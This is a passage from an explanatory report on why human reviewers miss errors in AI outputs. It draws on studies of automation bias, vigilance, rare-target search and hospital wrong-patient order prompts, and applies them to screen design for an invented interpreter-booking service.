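Automation neglect alone can't make the AI's help harmful, because even half of a useful correction is an improvement. The harm comes from the radiologists' other mistake, which was treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both are based partly on the same X-ray, so if the AI is reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, its prediction adds less than it seems to. Suppose that, given what she has seen, the true *L* is only 2. The correct probability is then 33%. If she instead uses 8 with a weight of 0.5, she arrives at 41%, which is too high despite the reduced weight.

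Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these two mistakes, using either the radiologist alone or the AI alone would be best for most patients. Many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they used other standards. The classifier is old, and radiologists might treat a newer system differently, especially if it explained its predictions in words.

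### How people can trust an AI both too much and too little

The radiologists' results seem to contradict those of the teachers and physicians, partly because the experiments could detect different kinds of mistakes by reviewers. Goulas and colleagues showed the teachers only wrong marks, so their experiment could detect teachers who followed the machine too readily but not teachers who would reject correct marks.

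Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts 80% of each. She accepts eight of the ten wrong answers, so a researcher who looked only at those ten would diagnose automation bias. She also overrules 18 of the 90 right answers. Even if she corrects the other two wrong answers, she ends up with 74 right answers, compared with 90 for the AI alone. A researcher who compared those totals would say she gave the AI too little weight.

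The participants also differed in the evidence they had of their own. A radiologist has years of practice reading X-rays and can do it without help. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about their imaginary patients except the label, so they had no independent opinion to compare it with. Most reviewers at the booking service would be similarly limited if they saw only the booking screen. A reviewer who had just spoken to the client would be more like the radiologist with the clinical history.

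The form of the suggestion may matter too. Beck and colleagues' participants had to accept or reject a finished answer, and accepting was easiest. The radiologists saw a probability and had to give their own, so they couldn't simply approve the AI's answer. No experiment described here varied all of these features at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### From the laboratory to daily work

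Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than they are in ordinary review. More than half of the figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' test were wrong, and a third of the programming tasks contained a silent error. On the booking service's list of flagged bookings, only about one in 27 would be an error. People tend to search less carefully when errors are rare, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them in daily work than in these experiments.

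The tasks were also short. Beck and colleagues' participants checked ten tables and the teachers marked one exercise, so neither experiment could show how well people check after six hours or under a quota. Beck and colleagues suspect that having to type corrections would be a greater burden in a longer task.

Other differences could make real reviewers better, since they may know their clients and the rules and may have to answer for mistakes. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* had never needed to know how companies count emissions. An accountant who does this for a living would presumably catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on definitions.

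Some evidence from medicine supports this. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. A clinician reviewing notes of her own consultation likely has an advantage over a reviewer in an office, because she remembers what the patient said. Even so, clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

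*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use, which suggests that they, too, are far from complacent. But the drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so many of the edits may have been cuts. The studies commonly measured how much the text changed, which doesn't show what share of the errors clinicians caught. For example, a doctor could shorten a message and make it friendlier but leave in the wrong dose.

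## Why people stop looking when errors are rare

When errors are as rare as at the invented booking service, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, for at least three reasons. Their attention may fade during a long session. If they have other things to do, they may neglect a system that has been working well. Or they may come to expect correct bookings and want stronger evidence before they reject one. People tend to call all of these complacency, but a manager needs to know which one is happening, because a break may restore tired reviewers' attention but won't change what they expect to find.

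### Attention during a long watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of fading attention in the 1940s, at the request of the Royal Air Force. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock-like dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

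*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a manager's reminder to reviewers to stay alert probably won't help much.

Researchers still disagree about whether people get worse at recognising the signal, become more reluctant to report it, or spend part of the session not looking. A 1995 analysis found that people became worse at recognising signals in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered. Critics replied in 2016 that many of these tests produce almost no false alarms. A person who becomes more reluctant to report should raise fewer false alarms as well as catch fewer signals. If she raised hardly any false alarms to begin with, only the drop in catches is visible,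 so she appears to have become worse at recognising the signal.

However, the clock test is a poor model of reading bookings. A double step lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. A booking stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Donald Broadbent, another British psychologist, concluded in 1971 that people do not get worse at detecting signals that stay in view. Mackworth's result applies more to monitoring live calls than to reading bookings at one's own pace, although a tired reviewer can still skim and miss errors.

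### Neglecting a steady machine

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty participants do three tasks at once in a flight simulator, over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automated routine that was supposed to detect malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice when it did.

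For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the alternating one.

When monitoring was the only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that the failures were easy enough to see and that half an hour of watching wasn't too tiring. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, they probably checked the routine less because those tasks needed constant attention, and they had little reason to neglect them, even for a moment, to check a routine that had behaved the same way for 20 minutes.

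The experiment mainly compared constant with varying reliability, and it showed that busy people watch a system less closely when it behaves predictably. It is often taken as proof that people check a more accurate system less, but high versus low reliability was not its main comparison. At the booking service, a reviewer who also answers the phone would be at greater risk than one who only reviews. Hiring experienced staff may not solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, reports that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

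### Rare targets in cluttered images

People can also miss errors when they have only one task and as much time as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in cluttered images and found that they performed badly when targets were rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss targets more often when targets are rare.

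*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* covers millions of searches in a smartphone game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Since players were still finding other illegal items, the result suggests that a reviewer who regularly catches wrong languages could still overlook a kind of error that she sees once a year.

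Some of these misses may be mistakes in responding. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people who seldom find a target get used to answering "no" very quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. But hasty answers can't explain all the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce them, including one that forced people to answer more slowly. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets instead inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

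### Sensitivity and the criterion

*Signal detection theory* separates a person's ability to recognise errors from her willingness to report them. In this model, each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct ones seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects every output above a certain level of suspicion, called her *criterion*. Her *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the difference in average suspicion between wrong and correct outputs, measured in standard deviations.

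Suppose that suspicion follows a normal distribution for both kinds of output, with the average correct output at 0 and the criterion at *k*. Then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(k)$$

$$\text{catch rate} = 1 - \Phi(k - d')$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Raising the criterion lowers both rates. Raising the sensitivity increases the catch rate without adding false alarms.

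In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The 10% puts their criterion at 1.28, and the two percentages together give a sensitivity of 1.13.

Now suppose the booking service's reviewers have the same sensitivity and become stricter about what counts as an error because errors are rare. They check 800 flagged bookings, 30 of which are wrong.

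| Criterion | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 44% | 10% | 13 | 77 |
| 2.05 | 18% | 2% | 5 | 15 |

The reviewers can still tell right bookings from wrong ones as well as before, but they miss eight more errors a week. In return, they raise 62 fewer false alarms, so the higher criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

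$$k^{*} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{\text{correct outputs}}{\text{wrong outputs}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If missing an error wasted no more time than raising a false alarm, the reviewers should accept nearly every booking, since accepting all 800 unread would be right 770 times. But a failed appointment wastes 200 minutes and a repair takes 10, so missing an error wastes 190 minutes more than catching it. If a false alarm also wastes 10 minutes, the best criterion is 0.83. The reviewers would then catch 62% of the errors and raise 156 false alarms. With these times, both criteria in the table are too high.

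### Evidence that the criterion moves

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where about half the images contained a target to searches where 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people set a much higher criterion for reporting one, by 1.8 times the typical variation between people. The change in their sensitivity, or ability to tell images with a target from images without one, was small and not statistically significant.

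The true shift may be smaller. Small studies tended to find larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish only their striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. The opposite happens in some classification tasks without feedback, where people begin to include borderline cases in a category as examples of it become rarer. A reviewer who never hears how her bookings turned out might therefore start to reject correct ones that look slightly odd.

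Feedback on misses affects people differently from feedback on every decision. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. If the booking service tells reviewers how their decisions turned out, it would probably do better to report failed appointments than to confirm every successful one.

Some evidence doesn't fit a change in the criterion. A higher criterion should reduce false alarms as well as catches, but in the experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of the rarer targets without raising fewer false alarms.

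Boredom may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, partly because so much earlier research points to one. If they are right, the problems of rare errors and fading attention are less separate than older experiments suggested, and a break might help with both.

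### When the AI improves

A better AI makes errors rarer, which can make its reviewers less useful even if they adjust optimally to the change. Suppose the booking system improves and only 15 of the 800 flagged bookings are wrong. With the same costs as before, the best criterion rises from 0.83 to 1.46, and the catch rate falls from 62% to 37%. The AI makes half as many errors, but the number that escape review drops only from about 11.5 a week to 9.4. If the reviewers had kept their old criterion, fewer than six would have escaped, but they would have raised 159 false alarms instead of 56.

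Making errors rarer is still worthwhile, because people can miss fewer in total even when they miss a larger share. Suppose people miss 5% of targets when 500 of 1,000 images contain one, so they miss 25. If only ten images contain a target and the miss rate quadruples to 20%, they miss two.

For very rare kinds of error, though, the gain may disappear. In the luggage game, an item that appeared in 1% of bags and that players missed 8% of the time would get through eight times in 10,000 bags. An item that appeared in 0.15% of bags and that they missed 73% of the time would get through about 11 times. These figures come from the edges of the two groups of items, so the comparison is rough.

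An old measurement can also mislead a manager. If she found a catch rate of 62% last year and assumes it still holds, her estimate of how many errors now escape will be about 40% too low.

### From X-rays to bookings

In a search experiment, the target is somewhere in the image, but a booking screen may contain no sign of the error, so the reviewer has to decide whether to open the original request or phone the client. If errors are rare, she may stop doing either, leaving her with less evidence of errors. If she looks only at the screen, her sensitivity to an error that doesn't show there, such as the wrong language on the request, is zero. Rarity could therefore reduce her sensitivity as well as raise her criterion, so the finding that sensitivity stays about the same may not apply to documents.

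Participants in search experiments also know what they are looking for, whereas bookings can be wrong in at least six ways. But participants often get immediate feedback and work through hundreds of images in a row, which may make the effect of rarity larger than in an office.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides some more direct evidence about AI outputs. Some of the AI's code visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 attempts when the task came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only for the next task. However, the 11 attempts came from six people, and the overall fix rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

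*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw an AI make (one, three or five). It was designed to measure how much they used the AI afterwards, not how many errors they would catch.

### Is checking less a mistake?

Checking a reliable system less can be sensible. In the optimal-effort model of checking, the best amount of time to spend on each output also falls as errors become rarer, and a pilot who watches a working gauge has less attention for steering. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss a few errors, so a missed error doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked too little given the error rate, the harm a missed error would do, and the attention that checking takes from other tasks. In the 1993 experiment, people with the alternating routine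 noticed more failures while doing the same tasks, so the others could have noticed more too. Whether they should have depends on how much the extra attention would have worsened their steering.

Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the AI had done well so far. Some did so deliberately, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when she was very busy she might not even notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. It describes such shortcuts as practical but predicts that they will lead to poor oversight as AI agents become more capable.

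The main weakness in the defence of checking less is that it depends on people knowing the error rate, which they usually estimate from the errors they notice. The booking reviewers with the higher criterion catch five errors among 800 bookings. If they take that for the total, they will believe about 0.6% of the bookings are wrong, when the true figure is 3.75%. They may then raise their criterion further, catch even fewer errors and conclude that the AI has improved.

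### What bankers say

Banks have begun to worry about this as they give AI systems more work. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The company asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common answer (34%), followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval (17%).

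The survey measured what bankers fear, not how many errors their reviewers miss, and its sponsor has a commercial interest in the subject. The question also defined automation bias as deferring to the algorithm instead of using one's own judgement, so respondents would have chosen it whether they were thinking of bored reviewers or trusting ones.

Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker that people get bored and tune out if they check something every day and never find anything wrong. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, was more concerned about trust. He said AI output has become so good that he can see why people might not verify it as they should.

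Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, had expected the skills gap or incentives to come first. She pointed out that employees rewarded for speed will probably accept whatever the AI produces. Checking less would be a sensible response to a bad incentive, and breaks or reminders wouldn't change it.

Thorough checking can also take more time than the AI saves. Hall gave the example of a system that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He said companies are under commercial pressure to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours. A bank that leaves them out has no budget for them, so its reviewers will have to check faster, however many errors there are.

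## Designing the screen and the steps of a review

A bank that can't spend 11 hours checking each loan can still change how its reviewers use the time they have. The design of the screen affects what they see first, which evidence they can easily get to and which answer takes the least effort. Researchers have tested some of these design choices with AI suggestions, but the largest trials took place in hospitals and dealt with doctors ordering a drug or a scan in the wrong patient's record.

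### Warnings before the work begins

Before they open their first item, reviewers often see a notice that the AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such notices in three experiments. Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease in pictures of dark and light cells. The more common colour determined the diagnosis. For 60 pictures, participants saw a suggestion from a supposed AI, which was wrong about ten. All ten had the same narrow 60/40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

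In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some got no figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The third also included a group that saw no recommendations. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

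| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Told that 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Warnings seemed to help in the first two experiments, but in the third, the same warning as in the second made no significant difference while the AI was on. Mistakes also became more common in the second half of that phase, even among people who had read the warning, so any caution it produced may have worn off within 60 pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still helped people once the AI was off, but the evidence is weak because the difference between 15% and 24% wasn't statistically significant.

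They also recommend stressing an AI's error rate over its accuracy. But in the first experiment, the students who read "20% wrong" did not do significantly better than those who read "80% correct".

People followed the bad advice even though they knew the AI made mistakes. Over 80% of the participants who had the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A general warning repeats what people already know, so it might help more to name the kind of case the AI gets wrong, such as requests for Cantonese, but Vicente and Matute did not test that.

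In the first experiment, students who had read a notice made no more mistakes than the others on pictures that the AI got right. But most of those pictures were so easy that hardly anyone misjudged them, so the result is weak evidence about whether notices cause false alarms in harder work.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

On the same pictures, people with the AI were wrong about a third of the time, compared with only 4% for the group that never had it. The pictures weren't hard, so many participants must have accepted a wrong suggestion when they would have found the right answer alone. This is a good reason to have reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer.

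*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested steps of this kind, which it calls cognitive forcing. Some people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, others had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these steps than when they simply got a suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a manager who adopts those designs should expect complaints.

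In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge imaginary defendants, and varied only whether they received an AI's advice before or after giving their own judgement. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came first.

Hiding the AI's answer altogether would also lose its help. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people without the AI misjudged 13% of the pictures with the opposite 40/60 split, which the AI labelled correctly, while people with the AI misjudged only 3% to 5%. It is therefore better to show the AI's answer after the reviewer has entered her own. If the two differ, she should return to the evidence rather than just choose the answer that seems more plausible, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were bad at combining their own readings with the AI's.

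Answering first may also help when errors are rare. A reviewer who expects every booking to be correct can click "approve" without reading anything. If she has to enter the language from the request, software can compare her entry with the booking and find a mismatch even if she suspected nothing. If she misreads 2% of the requests, she will cause about 15 false alarms among the 770 correct bookings on the invented service's weekly list, but a second look should settle most of them.

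This argument is plausible but untested at realistic error rates, because Vicente and Matute's AI got one picture in six wrong. It also assumes that the request is correct. If the receptionist recorded the wrong language, the reviewer and the AI would both copy the mistake.

### Explanations and highlighting

Showing an explanation beside the AI's answer has had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which explanations increased it. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together.

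One possible reason is that an explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. If the booking system writes that Ms Chen is "an experienced interpreter who suits the client's needs", the reviewer has more to read but no facts to check. If it instead shows "Languages: Chinese" from the interpreter's profile, she can see that the system never established whether Ms Chen speaks Cantonese. The second kind of explanation links the answer to the source record, and it should quote that record exactly because a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

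Highlighting is another way to direct attention. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code with highlights. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts that a separate model predicted a programmer would change. Highlighting the parts to which the code-writing model had assigned the lowest probability did not help.

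A service should probably base its highlights on past corrections rather than on the AI's own confidence. Highlighting only low-confidence fields would leave the AI's most confident errors unmarked. With either method, an unmarked field may look as if someone has already checked it. When reviewers are looking for errors that look correct, it is safer to use highlights to decide what to read first than to decide what to skip.

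### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals have tested, on millions of orders, whether the evidence is on the screen and what the reviewer has to do with it. A wrong-patient order is a mistaken assignment, much like a wrong booking. The drug exists, the dose is normal and the patient is real, but the order belongs in someone else's record.

In these studies, the computer asked doctors to check assignments they had made themselves, so they already knew which patient they meant. A booking reviewer, however, checks a choice that an AI made and can find out what the client wanted only from the request or the client.

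In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) needed to count wrong-patient orders so they could test remedies. They searched the order log for a sequence they named *retract and reorder*, in which a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and then places the same order for a different patient within another ten minutes.

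Researchers phoned clinicians soon after such events and found that 170 of 223 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Using this method, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders, with one clinician in six making the mistake at least once. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such errors a year at an average hospital.

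A service can adapt the method to other mistakes. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) looked at a year of orders in one large health system. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within half an hour, and replaced 112,114 of those with an order for the same patient that differed in a detail such as the dose. The booking service could count bookings that a reviewer approves, then cancels and makes again with another interpreter.

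The measure has a serious weakness, because it counts only errors that the clinician noticed:

**retract-and-reorder events = wrong-patient orders × share that the clinician soon reverses**

Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders for the wrong patient and reverse 500 of them within minutes. A new prompt then stops 200 wrong orders. If the doctors would have reversed all 200 anyway, the count of reversed orders falls from 500 to 300, a 40% improvement, but 500 wrong orders still go ahead. If the prompt instead prevents the same share of the errors doctors would reverse and the errors they would miss, a 40% fall in the count means 40% fewer wrong orders go ahead. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured what share of wrong-patient orders the method detects.

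### Photographs and distinct names

A hospital can make it easier for doctors to notice that they have opened the wrong patient's record without asking them to do anything extra. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) studied an emergency department in Boston where registration staff began systematically photographing patients in 2018. The photograph appeared in the banner at the top of the patient's record.

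Over two years, doctors and other practitioners placed 2.56 million orders, 23% of them with a photograph on display. There were 186 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders without a photograph and 133 with one, a 28% reduction. After adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were, Salmasian and colleagues estimated a 43% reduction in the odds of such an event. Six handheld cameras and their accessories cost less than $1,600, and the researchers expected running costs of about $1,000 a year, though staff also spent time taking the pictures.

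The hospital did not randomly assign photographs to patients. The most urgent patients were less likely to have one, but they had fewer wrong-patient orders, perhaps because doctors paid them more attention. This difference would make photographs look less effective than they are, which explains why the adjusted figure is larger. Other differences between the groups could have biased the result in either direction. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds with a photograph at a children's hospital system, but that study wasn't randomised either.

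A later randomised trial supports the result. AHRQ, the US agency that funds research on healthcare quality, summarises the trial in *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*. Clinicians saw the photograph in the banner, in a pop-up window that they had to click to continue, or in both. All three arrangements significantly reduced wrong-patient orders compared with no photograph. The pop-up did not do significantly better than the banner, and adding it to the banner brought little extra benefit. The summary gives no figures, so a modest difference between the arrangements could still exist.

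Distinctive names can help in the same way. Many hospitals used to register newborns as "Babygirl Jackson" or "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that one newborn intensive care unit cut the odds of a near miss by 36% when it added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". This was a before-and-after comparison.

Showing the client's original request beside the booking, with both dates of birth at the top, would help a reviewer tell apart two clients called Maria Santos. A photograph wouldn't help a reviewer who has never met the client. Seeing the evidence isn't always enough, though. Most of Beck and colleagues' participants accepted figures that broke rules shown on the same screen.

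### Confirming or re-entering

In the second part of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. The first group worked as usual. The second group saw a window with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and could dismiss it with one click. The third group had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

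Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% range 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). A clinician can click to answer the general question "Is this right?" without reading the name, but she has to find out whose record is open before she can type.

A clinician who sees a patient's details on the screen may still not compare them with the patient she has in mind. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a hospital where clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. Near misses fell by 35% in eight weeks, but some errors continued. This kind of check works better if the details are hidden, but the window covered only about three quarters of the screen, so a hurried clinician could copy them from the part still visible.

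Testing the design also matters. Before the launch, that hospital's team found that some orders went through without a prompt. When they first switched the system on for the emergency department, it came on throughout the hospital.

The question can be about something other than the patient's identity. Galanter, Falck and Burns (2013) evaluated an alert that prompted doctors for a diagnosis to match the drug. A doctor who has opened the wrong patient's record may notice that this patient doesn't have the disease the drug is meant to treat.

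All of these prompts take time. In Adelman and colleagues' trial, typing the details added 6.6 seconds to a session. In the emergency department, it added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system well. Those clinicians may have become quicker at checking, or learned to type without checking.

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tracked the effect of a prompt for longer. Five emergency departments introduced a window that clinicians could not close for 2.5 seconds, after which they had to confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Two years later, they were still 24.8% below the original rate.

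Clinicians looked at the window for an average of 4.2 seconds, which added about two minutes to a shift. But so few sessions involved the wrong patient that doctors spent 1.5 hours looking at about 1,300 windows for each event prevented.

The cost depends on how common the errors are:

$$\text{time per error prevented} = \frac{\text{time per question}}{\text{error rate} \times \text{share prevented}}$$

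Suppose a ten-second question about language prevents 40% of the errors at the booking service. Among the flagged bookings, where 3.75% are wrong, preventing one error takes about 11 minutes. Among the other 9,000 bookings, where 0.22% are wrong, it takes over three hours, about as much time as the failed appointment would waste. So the service should ask the question only about flagged bookings. The 40% figure comes from doctors who knew which patient they meant, so it is only a rough guide.

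### Rejecting and approving in batches

If accepting a booking takes one click and rejecting it opens a long form, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to type a correction made people reject fewer figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. Having the reviewer enter her own answer first makes the effort equal, because she types the language whether the booking is right or wrong. Rejecting it then takes no extra work until she has to find another interpreter.

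Batch approval makes accepting even cheaper. Suppose the screen lists 20 flagged bookings with an "approve all" button. With an error rate of 3.75%, the chance that a page contains at least one wrong booking is

$$1 - 0.9625^{20} \approx 53\%$$

A reviewer who clicks the button without reading will therefore pass an error on more than half of the pages.

None of the hospital trials tested batch approval. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest trial, which randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to have either one patient's record open at a time or up to four. Over nearly 4.5 million ordering sessions, the limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders. But clinicians who were allowed four records usually had only one open when they placed an order, so the two groups worked similarly. In the Boston emergency department,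 the odds of an error were about 6% higher for each extra tab a practitioner had open. Salmasian and colleagues warn that this may not be cause and effect, since people may open more tabs when they are busy.

Seeing similar bookings together can help a reviewer notice a repeated error. If she sees one Cantonese-speaking client matched with an interpreter whose profile says "Chinese", she may not notice a problem. If she sees 12 in a row, she may suspect that the system has misread a rule. The screen could group such bookings but still require a separate decision on each.

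### A new screen for the booking service

Suppose the service's current screen shows the AI's booking with a reassuring paragraph about the interpreter and a large "approve" button. The table shows how the screen could change.

| Step | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | Notice that AI can make mistakes | Recent examples of wrong bookings, by type | The general warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment did not significantly reduce mistakes while the AI was on |
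| Opening a booking | AI's choice already filled in | AI's choice hidden until the reviewer has answered | Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice did more harm when it came first |
| Evidence | Request two clicks away | Request and dates of birth in view | Salmasian and colleagues found fewer errors with a photograph in view |
| Question | "Approve?" | "Which language did the client ask for? Where and when? Is there anyone to avoid?" | Typing prevented more errors than clicking in the trial by Adelman and colleagues |
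| AI's reasons | Paragraph praising the interpreter | Exact words from the interpreter's certificates | Explanations had no reliable benefit in the studies that Vicente and Matute cite |
| Rejecting | Opens a long form | Takes the same typing as accepting | Beck and colleagues found that extra typing reduced rejections |
| Finishing | "Approve all" | One decision per booking | Over half of the pages would contain an error |

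Nobody has tested these changes together, and several of the findings come from tasks quite unlike booking interpreters. The service could give the new screen to a random half of its reviewers before replacing the old one.

For example, a daughter may write in her request that her mother speaks Cantonese and must not meet her former husband. The AI books a male interpreter whose profile lists his language as "Chinese", and the booking looks correct on the old screen. The new screen has a required question about people to avoid. The reviewer reads the email and enters "Cantonese" and the former husband's name. The software then stops the booking because it finds no Cantonese certificate for the interpreter. It would also have stopped the booking if the interpreter had been the former husband.

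The new screen doesn't help the reviewer notice that a receptionist recorded a client's language wrongly, unless the client's own words are on file. Otherwise, the reviewer has to phone the client. Suppose that 300 of the 800 flagged bookings are for clients who have never confirmed their language, and that these include eight of the ten such errors. At three minutes a call, phoning all 300 would take 15 hours. If everyone answered, the calls would catch eight errors that the reviewer couldn't find by reading, and prevent about 25 hours of wasted appointments. The caller should ask "Which language do you speak at home?" rather than "You speak Mandarin, don't you?", since a client with little English may simply say yes.

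## Adding a second checker, human or machine

Reviewers miss some errors however good the screen is, and a common remedy is to have somebody else check the same work. Whether that is worth the time depends on how often the second checker misses the same errors as the first.

### How much two checks miss

Suppose that each reviewer at the invented booking service misses 30% of the 30 errors among the flagged bookings, or nine a week. If two reviewers check every flagged booking and either can stop it, an error escapes only when both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, that happens to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors, about three a week. But their misses are probably related. With a miss rate of *m* for each checker and a correlation of ρ (rho) between their misses,

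$$\text{joint miss rate} = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

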